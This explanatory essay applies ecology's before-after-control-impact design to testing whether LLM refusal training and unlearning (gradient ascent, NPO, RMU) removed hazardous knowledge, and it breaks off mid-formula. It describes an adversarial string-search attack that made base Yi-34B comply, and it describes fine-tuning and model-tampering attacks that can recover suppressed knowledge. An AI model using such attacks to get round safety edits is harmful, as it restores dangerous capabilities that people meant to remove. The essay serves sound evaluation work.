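# Verifying that safety fine-tuning and unlearning changed what a model can do

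## What is supposed to change when a model is edited for safety?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far, using its weights, which are numbers set by training and often run to many billions. Developers sometimes change a finished model's weights to make it safer. These model edits usually take one of two forms. Refusal training is further training that teaches a model to decline certain requests. Unlearning tries to remove chosen knowledge or abilities from a model without retraining it from scratch. The base model is the model just before the edit, and the edited model is the result.

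Developers usually check whether an edit worked by testing whether the edited model scores lower than the base model. A lower score can mean that the ability is gone, that the model still has the ability but the test no longer brings it out, or that the edit disturbed the test in some other way.

### Weights, fine-tuning and scores

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) describes knowledge in a language model as spread over many parameters (weights) and entangled, so that a change aimed at one fact can disturb others. A developer can't look up the entry for a toxin and delete it, as they could in a database, but can train the model further.

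That further training is called fine-tuning. The developer chooses examples and a loss, a number that is high when the model gives low probability to the text the developer wants. An optimiser then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many small batches of examples. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the open model Llama-2-7B on 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors. Their loss was the negative log probability the model gave to each token of an answer, averaged over the answer. Five passes through the data raised the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0.36 to 0.98, where 1 is the maximum. The procedure requires only that the loss fall, not that the weights change in any particular way. The same is true when the aim is to make a model forget.

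A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for marking, and a score is the share of answers that the rule counts as right. The score depends heavily on the rule. If the model writes its answer freely, a refusal counts as wrong. If the tester instead compares the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D and takes the most probable as its answer, every question gets an answer, and random guessing scores 25% on average.

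### Refusal training

The training data pairs requests with the replies the developer wants. For example, it pairs a request for a nerve agent recipe with a short refusal, and a question about how nerve agents harm the body with a helpful answer. Without examples like the second, a model may learn to refuse any request that contains the words "nerve agent".

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent example of safety fine-tuning. Beam is an open-weight model (anyone can download its weights) with 501.3 billion parameters. The company collected plainly harmful requests, jailbreak attempts (prompts designed to get around a refusal) and harmless requests that look harmful. A model with the written safety policy in its prompt produced several candidate replies to each request, along with its reasoning. A judge model discarded candidates that helped with harm or refused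 a harmless request. The company then had the reasoning rewritten as general deliberation that didn't recite the policy, and removed the policy from the prompt before training. It repeated this process in rounds, each time searching for prompts that still made the new version fail and adding them to the data. Safety examples made up 1.6% of the final fine-tuning set for the model that served as safety teacher, and reinforcement learning followed.

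Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones, averaged over conversation turns and categories of harm. Both figures measure Beam's willingness to help. A refusal rate doesn't show how good the help would be if Beam complied with the requests it declines.

### Unlearning

Unlearning starts from two bodies of text. The forget set holds the material to be removed and the retain set holds material that should stay. The usual ideal, as Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, set it out, is an edited model that behaves like one trained on the retain set alone. Such a retain-only model is rarely available for comparison, because training a large model again costs too much. (Filtering hazardous text out of the training data beforehand is another remedy, and involves no edit to a finished model.)

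The crudest method, gradient ascent, is fine-tuning in reverse: the optimiser raises the loss on the forget set. The trouble is that this loss has no ceiling. The optimiser can go on making the forget-set answers less likely long after they have stopped appearing, and the rest of the model's language suffers. Gradient difference adds a counterweight:

L(w) = −L_forget(w) + λ · L_retain(w)

Here w are the weights, and L_forget and L_retain are the ordinary training losses on the two sets. Lowering L therefore means making the model worse on the forget set while keeping it good on the retain set, and λ sets how much the retain set counts. The method gets closer to gradient ascent as λ shrinks, while a large λ may leave the loss on the forget set almost unchanged.

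Maini and colleagues used λ = 1 and found the two aims hard to separate. As Llama-2-7B forgot the authors in the forget set, its answers about the other invented authors also got sharply worse. Answers about real authors, a less closely related subject, suffered less, and answers about general facts barely changed. They tried four methods and judged none effective. One edited model, asked about an author's career, began a sentence sensibly but ended it by repeating the word "running".

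*Negative preference optimisation*, or NPO, was a response to this kind of collapse. It borrows from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of replies, one better and one worse. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) keeps only the worse half, treating every answer in the forget set as a dispreferred reply. The loss depends on the ratio of the probability that the edited model gives such an answer to the probability that a frozen copy of the base model gives it. As this ratio falls towards zero, the loss pushes the edited model less, whereas gradient ascent keeps pushing. NPO's remaining weakness is that the probability a forget-set answer loses must go to other outputs, since probabilities sum to one. Shankar and colleagues point to work in which much of it went to paraphrases of the same answer.

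*Representation misdirection for unlearning*, or RMU, targets a model's activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer passes to the next, rather than its output. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) pick a fixed random direction. They then fine-tune the weights of only three layers so that, on hazardous text, the activations at one chosen layer move towards a large vector in that direction. On ordinary text (they used Wikipedia articles), a retain term keeps the activations close to their old values. Later layers can do little with the scrambled activations they receive on hazardous text.

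*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) compares the effect of RMU to a step function. RMU is very sensitive to keywords, and once a hazardous concept appears in a prompt, the internal representations of all later tokens are distorted. Some part of the model must presumably still detect the hazardous topic for this to happen, so the word "unlearning" doesn't quite fit.

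A method's name is a poor guide to what it does. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, sort unlearning methods by intention. They put gradient ascent and NPO among the methods that aim to remove knowledge, and RMU among those that aim only to suppress its effects, although Li and colleagues present RMU as removal. The suppression group also includes a form of refusal training, also tried by Maini and colleagues, that pairs each forget-set question with one of a hundred versions of "I do not know the answer". Ren and colleagues also collect findings that many methods intended to remove knowledge act like suppression in practice.

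### The two standard tests

Two benchmarks recur throughout this literature, and new methods such as *ICCU* (2026) still report results on both. The one for hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which contains 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) counts 1,273 in biology and 408 in chemistry; the rest concern cybersecurity. Specialists wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000. They left out truly dangerous information and asked about its precursors, neighbours and components, so the score measures hazardous knowledge only indirectly. To check the proxy, Li and colleagues held back 122 biology questions that were too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, scored similarly on these and on the public questions, both before and after RMU.

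On the same model, RMU lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, not far above guessing, while the score on MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. SCRUB, the best of three older methods at lowering the biology score, left it at 43.8% and reduced the MMLU score by about seven points. But RMU's small average drop on MMLU included large drops in the virology and computer security sections, so the edit removed harmless knowledge along with the hazardous.

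Some language models could pick the right answer to many of WMDP's biology questions from the options alone, so *Deep Ignorance* (2025) uses a more robust subset of 868. WMDP also does not measure whether a model is willing to help with harmful requests. Most of its questions are innocuous in themselves, as *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) observes, and models seldom refuse them. In the *Code World Model* tests, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b declined 0.6% of the biology questions and scored 86.3%, and the other three models declined none. Training a model to refuse every request for a weapon could therefore leave its WMDP score almost unchanged.

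TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, uses invented facts, which makes it less realistic but easier to control. GPT-4 made up 200 authors, with birthplaces, parents, prizes and books, and wrote 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers first fine-tune a model on all 200 and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. Because the authors are invented, the model can only have learned about those 2, 10 or 20 from the forget set, and researchers can easily make a retain-only model by fine-tuning a fresh copy on the remaining authors. With WMDP, they can't isolate the source of the knowledge or easily make a retain-only model. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, note that a capability may come from training records nobody has identified, and that a convenient forget set can miss some of them. But success on TOFU may not carry over to knowledge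 a model absorbed throughout its original training, which may well be harder to remove than facts it learned in five passes of fine-tuning.

### Three claims a developer may make

When a developer announces that an edit has made a model safe in some respect, the statement can mean at least three things.

The weakest change is that **the model declines** to give the hazardous answer when asked in the ordinary way. This stops an ordinary user, including one with bad intentions and little patience. Shankar and colleagues call roughly this behavioural suppression, and they consider it enough against casual attempts but not against anyone who systematically searches for a prompt that works.

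A stronger claim is that **the knowledge is hard to reach**, even for a determined user who has only a chat window or a paid connection to the model but will rephrase, role-play and run automated searches. Li and colleagues offered some evidence of this for RMU, using an attack that searches for a string of characters that will make a model comply. The attack succeeded in fewer than 50 steps on the base version of Yi-34B, a larger open model, while the edited version was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps and seven hours of computing. But they tried only one prompt from biology and one from cybersecurity, which is too few to support a general claim well.

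The strongest claim is that **the knowledge is no longer in the weights**. Only removing it protects against someone who has the weights and can fine-tune the model or alter its activations as much as they like. For an open-weight model such as Beam, that is anyone with enough hardware. Shankar and colleagues found no method in their survey that reliably removes knowledge from the weights.

Developers do not always keep these claims separate, and even the RMU paper is inconsistent about which one it makes. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the edited model's activations, found that they did little better than chance at picking the right answers, and concluded that the method does more than hide information superficially. They later acknowledge that, because it changes only three layers, RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". They also exclude fine-tuning after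 the edit from their threat model, because a company that keeps its weights private can always apply unlearning last, just before deployment. That is a reasonable defence of the middle claim for a closed model, but not for an open one.

An ordinary test gives the same result whether an edited model declines to answer, cannot access the knowledge it holds, or lacks that knowledge. Suppose a base model correctly answers, in its own words, 19 of 20 questions about Carmen Montenegro, a TOFU author who writes historical fiction. Three altered versions could then fail in different ways. The first has been trained to reply "I do not know" whenever her name comes up. In the second, her name scrambles the activations, so the answers are nonsense. The third is a retain-only model, which was never trained on data about her, and it makes up a genre and a birthplace. Each version scores about 0 out of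 20, the same drop of about 19 points.

Scoring answers by letter, as WMDP does, would help a little, because the version that says "I do not know" could not decline and may well pick the right letters. The scrambled version and the one never trained on text about her would both still score near 25%, which is also roughly what Zephyr-7B scored after RMU.

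## How do ecologists tell whether an intervention changed a site?

Ecologists often have to work out why a population fell when there are several possible causes. Suppose a power station starts releasing warm water into a bay, and a year later there are fewer crabs near the outfall. Crab numbers also vary with storms, temperature and breeding success, so the station may have had nothing to do with the fall. Comparing the outfall with another bay along the coast doesn't show whether the station caused it, because the two bays probably never had the same number of crabs.

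The Before-After-Control-Impact (BACI) design combines the two comparisons. Ecologists take counts at the affected place (the impact site) and at an unaffected one (the control site), before and after the intervention. They mostly use BACI where they can't randomly choose which sites to treat, as with dams, outfalls and nature reserves.

### The contrast

The estimated effect is the change at the impact site minus the change at the control site:

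effect = (I_after − I_before) − (C_after − C_before)

Here I and C are the average counts at the impact and control sites. In an invented example, the impact site has 50 crabs before the station opens and 25 after, while the control site has 40 before and 30 after.

A before-after comparison uses only the impact site and gives 25 − 50 = −25, which attributes the whole change between the two counts to the station. Comparing the two sites after the opening gives 25 − 30 = −5, which ignores the 10 more crabs that the impact site had before the opening. The BACI contrast is (25 − 50) − (30 − 40) = −15. It assumes that without the station the impact site would have lost 10 crabs, as the control site did, leaving 40 near the outfall instead of 25. The 40 is called the counterfactual, and nobody can observe it. Wauchope, Amano and colleagues note in *Evaluating Impact Using Time-Series Data* that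 economists call the same calculation difference-in-differences.

Comparing the change at a site with the change at a control site can reverse the sign of a result. *Design and Analysis of BACI Studies*, a teaching text (Schwarz, 2025), gives an example in which the average fish in a reservoir weighs 2.0 kg before a factory opens and 2.1 kg after. Over the same period, the average fish in a control lake goes from 1.8 to 2.0 kg. The reservoir's fish gained 0.1 kg, but judging by the control lake, they would have gained 0.2 kg without the factory, so its estimated effect is −0.1 kg.

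The subtraction is easy, but it is much harder to tell whether −15 is more than two bays would have drifted apart by chance. Ecologists argued over that for more than twenty years.

### Samples that are not replicates

Green described an early version of the design in a 1979 book on sampling for environmental biologists. In his example, a factory discharges waste into a river. A biologist takes several samples upstream and several downstream, once before the discharge begins and once after. The biologist then tests whether the gap between upstream and downstream has changed, using an analysis of variance, which compares the differences between group averages with the variation within groups. Green took a significant change in the gap as evidence of an impact.

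Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, described the common mistake of treating several samples from one site as if they came from several sites. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether maple leaves rot faster in 1 metre of water than in 10. She puts eight bags of leaves at one spot at each depth, collects them a month later, and finds a statistically significant difference. She has shown that the two spots differ, but she can't tell whether depth is the reason, because two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much. To find out, she needed to place bags at several spots at each depth.

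Hurlbert defined pseudoreplication as testing for a treatment effect when the treatment has no replicates or the supposed replicates are not independent. He found it in 27% of 176 experimental studies published since 1960, and in 48% of those that used statistical tests.

Researchers can commit pseudoreplication even when they have replicates, by pooling them. Hurlbert invented an experiment on whether foxes affect the sex ratio of voles, with two plots for each treatment. Males make up 63% and 56% of the voles caught in the first pair of plots, and 60% and 43% in the second pair. Three of the four figures are close together, but the fourth, 43%, comes from the plot with by far the most voles, 227 of the 303 caught. If the researcher adds up the animals in each pair, the percentages are 61% and 44%, and the difference is significant on a standard test. Averaging the plots instead gives 59.5%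 and 51.5%, with only two plots per treatment, which is very little data for judging an effect.

Green's river example has the same weakness. Twenty samples taken downstream on one day describe that stretch very well on that day, but they can't be used to estimate how much the gap between the two stretches changes from month to month when there is no discharge. Hurlbert thought it unreasonable to assume that the gap would otherwise stay constant. He argued that researchers with a single control area and a single impact area should give up significance tests and publish graphs and tables of the averages and their variability. He pointed to experiments that had fertilised whole lakes in Canada, which were convincing without any such test.

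### Replication in time

Stewart-Oaten, Murdoch and Parker (1986), in *Environmental Impact Assessment*, agreed with Hurlbert about Green's design but thought the problem could often be solved. Their version, which they called BACI, requires sampling both sites at the same time, on many dates before the intervention and many after. Each date contributes one number to the analysis, the count at the impact site minus the count at the control site. A t test (a standard test for a difference between two averages) then compares the differences from before the intervention with those from after. Twelve dates before and twelve after give 24 numbers, however many samples the team took on each date.

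Sampling on more dates matters more than taking more samples on each date, because populations fluctuate by chance. If the same years could be rerun many times, the population would differ each time with the luck of births, deaths and storms. A power station might shift the average over all those reruns. The population that actually lived in the bay is one run, which fluctuates around that average, and the samples scatter around the actual population. On this account, Green's mistake was to measure uncertainty by the scatter among one day's samples, which contains no information about how far the population fluctuates. The question is whether the average gap between the two sites changed when the station opened, even though Hurlbert was right that the gap itself changes constantly.

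Schwarz applies the same rule to a stream where biologists counted invertebrates in up to five small plots a year, for five years before a hydroelectric plant opened and five years after. He reduces the 45 counts to ten yearly averages before testing. Sampling more plots each year would not make up for having few years, because year-to-year variation would remain.

Hurlbert also objected that successive samples from one site resemble each other, so dates are not independent replicates. Stewart-Oaten and colleagues replied that only the differences between the two sites' counts have to be independent. The effect of a storm that lowers both counts for months largely cancels out in the difference, and the effect of a small local disturbance fades before the next sampling date. But events that are large, local and long-lasting can still make consecutive differences correlated. If that correlation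 is 0.2, the t statistic comes out too large by a factor of about √(1.2/0.8), or 1.22, which may be enough to undermine a borderline result but not a decisive one. Sampling more dates doesn't remove the inflation if the correlation stays the same.

Ecologists also narrowed the question to what this power station did to this bay. Nobody chose the station's site at random, which would matter a great deal in a study of power stations in general. But an impact assessment is only about this bay, so the bay does not have to represent any others. Hurlbert himself wrote twenty years later that valid tests exist for some kinds of experiment in which the treatment has no replicates.

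### More than one control

In a series of papers between 1991 and 1994, Underwood criticized the design on different grounds. Underwood (1994), in *On beyond BACI*, called any conclusion from a single control location "illogical". Two places can diverge without any intervention, so a divergence after an intervention doesn't show that the intervention caused it. He proposed asymmetrical designs, which compare one impact site with several controls. Ecologists using these designs attribute a change to the intervention only if the impact site changed by more than the controls changed relative to each other.

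The invented crab counts show what additional control sites add. Suppose there are four control sites, where the counts change by −10, −4, −16 and −10. The average is −10, so the estimated effect is still −15, and the impact site's change of −25 lies well outside the range of the controls. Now suppose the four changes are −10, +12, −30 and −12. The average and the estimated effect are the same, but one control site lost more crabs than the impact site did. A study with only the first control site would have produced the same numbers in both cases.

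Smokorowski and Randall, in *Cautions on using the Before-After-Control-Impact design in environmental effects monitoring programs*, summarise a 2001 reply by Stewart-Oaten and Bence. They argued that researchers choose a BACI control because it varies with the impact site, and so accounts for the weather and everything else that affects both, rather than drawing it at random from a population of sites. In their view, one good control is therefore enough, because the variation among other, less similar sites is irrelevant.

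The disagreement is largely about which data can show how far sites diverge without an intervention. Sampling both sites on the same dates, many times before the intervention, can show this for those two sites. One or two dates are too few, so Underwood's objection to such studies seems to me unanswerable unless they have more control sites.

Underwood also distinguished two kinds of response. In a pulse, the population changes and then recovers, as crabs might after a small oil spill. In a press, the change lasts, as it might beside an outfall that runs for decades. Which of these a team can detect depends on when it counts. Suppose a spill removes 20 crabs in the first year and the population is back to normal for the next four. The average effect over five years is −4 crabs, which is easy to miss. A team that counted only in the first year could mistake the pulse for a permanent loss.

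Some disturbances change how much a population fluctuates without changing its average size. Underwood (1991), in *Beyond BACI*, proposed sampling designs to detect such impacts. Suppose crab counts used to stay near 50, but an outfall makes them swing between 10 and 90. The average is still 50, so comparing averages shows no change, although a population that keeps falling to 10 is probably in more danger.

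### What the contrast assumes

The main assumption, called parallel trends, is that without the intervention, the impact site would have changed by the same amount as the control site. Ecologists can't check this directly because the intervention did take place. Instead, they check whether the two sites changed together before the intervention, which requires several counts from that period.

Ecologists can compare the gap between an impact site and a control site before and after an intervention, but sites often don't vary together even without one. *Assessing Effects of Unreplicated Perturbations* (Stewart-Oaten, Bence and Osenberg, 1992) cites a ten-year study of sunfish growth in eight lakes, in which half of the interpretable variation came from lakes having good and bad years at different times. Near the San Onofre nuclear power station in California, the gap between the impact and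 control sites in numbers of one marine worm shrank over the 30 months before start-up. If that trend had continued, a test would have wrongly attributed the later change to the station. Stewart-Oaten and colleagues advised leaving such a species out of the analysis, because any correction depends on a guess about how the trend would have continued.

Passing a check is weaker evidence than failing one. Wauchope and colleagues compared mergansers, a kind of duck, at a site in the north-eastern United States that became a protected area in 1997 with mergansers at a similar unprotected site. The trends before 1997 did not differ significantly (P = 0.09), and they counted the assumption as satisfied. With noisy counts, though, a real difference in trend can easily fail to reach significance. (Ecologists who need positive evidence of similarity, for instance to show that a restored site has recovered,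 use equivalence tests.)

The estimated effect also depends on whether changes are compared as differences or ratios. If a bad season removes a fixed number of crabs, the invented impact site would have had 40 without the station, so the effect is −15. If it removes a fixed share, the impact site would have kept 37.5 of its 50 crabs, because the control kept 75%, and the effect is −12.5. This disagreement is modest, but it can be much larger when the sites start with very different numbers. Suppose a control goes from 10 animals to 5 while the impact site goes from 100 to 60. By subtraction, the intervention removed 35 animals. By ratios, it apparently helped, because the impact site kept 60% of its animals while the control kept 50%.

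Ecologists usually handle proportional changes by taking logarithms, which turn ratios into differences. Stewart-Oaten and colleagues did this with nine years of counts of a small arthropod near San Onofre, all taken before the power station there started up. In the raw counts, the difference between the sites depended strongly on how abundant the animal was (P < 0.0001). After they took logarithms, the dependence was no longer significant (P = 0.16). They recommended choosing the scale using only the data from before start-up, since the station cannot have affected those. Their example still did not meet every assumption, because successive differences between the sites' transformed counts were correlated.

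The intervention must also not affect the control site, because any such effect, called spillover, biases the result. If warm water from the station caused 4 of the control site's 10 losses, the background change was only −6 and the station's true effect was −19, which the contrast understates as −15. If crabs fled from the outfall to the control site, the contrast would overstate the harm. A good control is far enough away to avoid spillover but close enough to share the same storms and seasons, and finding one takes some knowledge of how the water and the animals move.

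Even with a well-placed control, a lasting local event that affects only one site at about the time of the intervention could be mistaken for the intervention's effect. Stewart-Oaten and colleagues conceded that the counts alone would hardly reveal such an event. They recommended studying how the station, or any plausible alternative, could have caused the change.

### How much the simpler designs lose

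Christie, Amano and colleagues (2019) used simulations in *Simple study designs in ecology produce inaccurate estimates of biodiversity responses* to measure how much accuracy ecologists lose by leaving out controls or counts from before the impact. They simulated populations whose density changes abruptly when an impact occurs, and took the sizes of the changes and of the initial differences between sites from 47 real datasets. They ran 1,000 scenarios, each with 125 combinations of study length and number of sites, and repeated every combination 1,000 times. For studies with six time steps before the impact and six after, the table gives the share of runs in which each design's estimate had the right direction, and the share in which it was also within 30% of the true effect.

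| Design | What it compares | Right direction | Right direction and within 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BACI | Change at impact sites with change at control sites | at least 94.1% | at least 65.6% |
| Randomised trial | Randomly assigned impact and control sites, after the impact | at least 90.8% | at least 51.3% |
| Before-after | Impact sites before and after | about 76.3% | at least 22.4% |
| Control-impact | Impact and control sites, after the impact | about 74.7% | at least 20.4% |
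| After | Impact sites at the start and end of the period after the impact | about 49.8% | at least 9.3% |

Going from two impact and two control sites to 50 of each raised the share of before-after control-impact (BACI) estimates that fell within 30% of the true value by about a quarter. The gain was under 1% for the simpler before-after and control-impact designs. With more sites, their confidence intervals (the ranges meant to contain the true value) became narrower but were still centered on the wrong value.

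A BACI estimate is noisier than a before-after comparison because it combines four averages instead of two. If the averages are all independent and equally uncertain, its standard error is about 41% larger (a factor of √2). With two sites of each kind, the BACI confidence interval included zero in about 45% of runs.

The simulation favours BACI in one respect, because Christie and colleagues defined the true effect as the change at the impact sites minus the change at the control sites, which is exactly what BACI estimates. Parallel trends therefore held by construction. The figures are good evidence of how badly the simpler designs do when that assumption is true, but they are not evidence of how BACI does when it is false. For the same reason, I would not read much into BACI's lead over randomised trials.

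Smokorowski and Randall studied the Magpie River in Ontario, which has a hydroelectric dam. Until 2004, rules limited how fast the operator could raise or lower the flow, and from 2005 there was no limit. The researchers sampled fish and invertebrates there and in the Batchawana, an undammed river nearby, for three years before the change and six years after. They then reanalysed their data as if they had collected less of it.

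The researchers would have found no significant change in anything they measured if they had only compared the Magpie before and after the new flow regime. If they had only compared it with the control river, the Batchawana, after the change, they would have found significantly less diverse fish in the Magpie and could easily have blamed the new regime. But the Magpie's fish were already less diverse before the change, and the full design, which used both the control river and the earlier years, showed no significant effect on fish diversity.

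Skipping years was nearly as harmful. Sampling invertebrates only in the first, third and fifth years after the change would have shown a significant fall in abundance, because those happened to be poor years in the Magpie, while sampling only in the second, fourth and sixth would have shown none. Fish biomass showed no significant effect over the first three years, but a test on the differences between the rivers found one in years four to six, so stopping early would also have misled them. The delay makes sense if most of the small fish they caught take three to five years to complete a generation.

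The study's results are less clear than its abstract suggests. Smokorowski and Randall describe the BACI results as robust to the statistical model, but their t test found a significant effect on fish biomass and their analysis of variance found none in any period. They also treated stretches of the same river as independent replicates, so the fish tests compared 22 to 24 differences from before the flow rules changed with up to 48 from after. Stewart-Oaten's rule of one difference per date would have left three from before and six from after. A three-year drought also began in 2005, the year the rules changed, and a dammed river may respond to drought differently from an undammed one. The study's lesson about dropping controls and years is more reliable than any of its individual P values.

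### Estimating the change

Stewart-Oaten and colleagues argued in 1992 that no test would remove such problems. Other ecologists had proposed a randomisation test, which shuffles the labels "before" and "after" among the differences and counts how often chance alone produces a gap as large as the real one. This test doesn't assume that the data follow a bell curve, but that assumption rarely does much harm, and the test still requires independent differences and parallel trends. It can also mislead when the counts are more variable in one period than in the other and the periods have unequal numbers of dates. A t test that allows for unequal variability is more reliable in that case.

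Their alternative was to rely less on significance tests and more on models. The researcher specifies how the population probably behaves, accounting for seasons, river flow and other relevant factors, and supports those choices with biology and checks against the data. The model is then used to estimate the size of the effect and its uncertainty. This is messier than a single P value and relies openly on judgement, but the size of an effect is more useful to know than whether it is statistically significant. A significant effect can be too small to matter, and an effect can be non-significant because the study was too small to detect it. *Evaluating impacts using a BACI design, ratios, and a Bayesian approach* (Conner, Saunders and colleagues, 2016) estimates the probability of an effect of a chosen size, for instance that restoring a habitat raised density by at least 20%.

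A model can also account for populations that were already rising or falling. If yearly elephant counts were 100, 90, 80, 70 and 60 before a hunting ban, and 55, 60, 65, 70 and 75 after it, the average would drop from 80 to 65 even though the ban apparently turned a decline into growth. An interrupted time series analysis fits one line to the counts before the intervention and another to those after, and estimates both the sudden jump and the change in slope. If there is a control site, the researcher subtracts its jump and change in slope from those at the treated site. For the mergansers, Wauchope and colleagues found no significant effect of protection when they compared averages (P = 0.38), but a clear improvement in trend (P = 0.01).

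When no single untreated site matches the impact site well, researchers can build a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of several untreated sites. They choose the weights so that the average closely follows the impact site before the intervention. For example, if one site has 40 crabs and another has 60, giving each a weight of one half matches an impact site with 50. If those two sites later have 30 and 46 crabs, the synthetic control is 38, and an impact site with 25 crabs has lost an estimated 13 to the intervention. Many combinations of sites could match a single count, so the method needs a long run of counts from before the intervention. Even then, it fails if the intervention affected any of the sites in the average.

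## How does that design carry over to a language model?

The BACI design carries over to a model edit if each "site" is one model tested on one task and test scores replace crab counts.

| In ecology | For a model edit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Site | One model tested on one task | Llama-3-8B on biology questions |
| Impact site | The edited model on the task the edit targets | Questions about hazardous biology |
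| Control site | The same model on another task, or an unedited model on the same task | History questions, or an untouched copy |
| Before | Scores of the base model | 70% on hazardous biology |
| After | Scores of the edited model | 40% on hazardous biology |
| Weather | Anything except the edit that changes scores | A new prompt template |
| Spillover | An effect of the edit on a control | Worse answers about ordinary biology |

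Unlike a crab population, a model's weights don't change by themselves, so any background change comes from how people run or test the model. For models that users reach over the internet, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists new system prompts (the developer's standing instructions), quantisation (storing weights less precisely), different graphics chips, and errors that send requests to misconfigured servers.

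AI researchers already use most parts of this design, but no published study seems to apply BACI by name to a model edit. The closest proposals concern AI's effects on society. In *Evaluating Generative AI Through Quasi-Experimental Design*, Chowdhury recommends quasi-experiments, which estimate an effect without random assignment, for questions such as how AI changes educational outcomes.

### Control tasks and control models

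A control task is one that the edit should not affect. Testing the edited model on both this task and the hazardous one reveals anything that lowers all of its scores, such as damage to its general command of language. A control model is an unedited model tested on the hazardous task at the same two times, before and after the other model is edited. It reveals changes in the test itself, such as stricter marking, but not general damage from the edit.

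A tester can use both an unedited model and an unrelated subject for comparison. Suppose an edited model's score falls from 70% to 40% on hazardous biology and from 65% to 60% on history. Over the same period, an unedited model's score falls from 70% to 66% on biology and from 65% to 64% on history because the marking became stricter. The edited model lost 25 points more on biology than on history, and the unedited model lost 3 points more, so the estimated effect of the edit is −22 points.

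Deciding how closely a control task should resemble the target is harder. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, compare three kinds of text: the forget set, text from the same field that the model should keep, and general text. For each, they measure how much an edit changes the sensitivity of the model's loss to its weights. Their "adjacency gap" is the change on the forget set minus the change on the same-field text.

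When they applied RMU to Llama-3.1-8B, sensitivity changed by 7.05% on hazardous text, 6.04% on neighbouring text and 0.24% on general text. RMU looks well targeted with general text as the control, because the gap is 6.81 points, but with neighbouring text the gap is only 1.01 points, less than the margin of error on the neighbouring figure alone (±1.19). Ataee and Triantafillou point out that a change in sensitivity doesn't prove that knowledge has gone, but the same spillover appears in perplexity, a simpler measure that is higher the worse a model predicts a text. RMU raised perplexity about 10,000-fold on the hazardous text and 100-fold on the neighbouring text, but left it unchanged on general text.

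A control task close to the target is more exposed to spillover from the edit, as with neighbouring bays. If scores on ordinary biology also fall, the tester can't tell whether the edit lowered them or something else affected every biology question. A control model avoids this problem because editing one model's file doesn't change another's.

### Why not run a true experiment?

A developer can easily copy a model, which an ecologist can't do with a bay, then edit one copy and give both the same test on the same day. The unedited copy is the counterfactual, so the developer doesn't have to assume parallel trends. Roth and Sant'Anna (2020) observe in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* that a single difference is enough if treatment is random or if untreated outcomes stay the same over time. A frozen model under fixed test conditions fits the second case about as well as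 anything could.

Developers who have the weights should therefore run the experiment. But comparing an edited copy with an unedited one shows only that the edit as a whole lowered the score. Further training on any material might have done the same, so developers also need a third copy given a sham edit, which is the same training procedure on irrelevant material. They still need control tasks to tell whether the model lost hazardous knowledge in particular or became worse at everything.

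Chance also affects training, for instance through the order of the examples, so each version needs more than one run. In *DecisionUnlearn-Bench*, Wu and Lim (2026) trained models to sort bank customers' requests, then retrained them without some of the examples. For one small model, leaving out a random 5% of the examples changed its answers at most about twice as much as repeating the training on identical data did.

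Outsiders usually can't run such an experiment on a closed model, because they see only the versions a company releases. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* reports that most companies publish test results from either before or after they add safeguards, but not both. Even results from after may not describe the model a company is serving. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that offer their own models over the internet. All nine gave their models versioned names, but none published enough for an outsider to verify that the model being served was the one in its safety documents. Changes behind a fixed name seem to be fairly common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 services over more than four months, which found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them.

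Outsiders can still compare models with each other. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compares how four American and four Chinese models respond to political prompts and to other harmful prompts of similar severity. The difference-in-differences estimate for refusals was 18.4 percentage points. However, about a quarter of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four gave a result at least as large (p = 0.243). Without GPT-4o and Gemini, the most permissive American models, the estimate was −0.9 points. With so few models, the result depends almost entirely on which ones serve as controls.

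When the intervention took place during a model's original training, the obstacle is cost. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) reduced it by running ten experiments in a single training run of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The experiments altered 1.8% of the training text in total, and an existing model trained without the alterations served as the control. One experiment could affect the results of another, but Bordt and Pawelczyk tested for this by continuing the training of existing models and found the effect negligible. Even so, few outsiders could afford a single run of this kind for a large model.

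Several changes may also be in effect at once. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude had become worse at coding. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three product changes: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that deleted its earlier reasoning, and an instruction to be brief. The changes began on different dates and affected different users, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. At first the company found the complaints hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the problem. The API, which programmers use to connect to the model directly, was unaffected. A user could have used it as a control by sending the same tasks through both Claude Code and the API, with the reasoning setting fixed on the API. The comparison could have shown that the model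 itself was probably not the cause.

### A difference-in-differences under another name

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget hazardous biology. They rated each result with an "unlearning score":

score = [(H_base − H_edited) − (U_base − U_edited)] / (H_base − 0.25)

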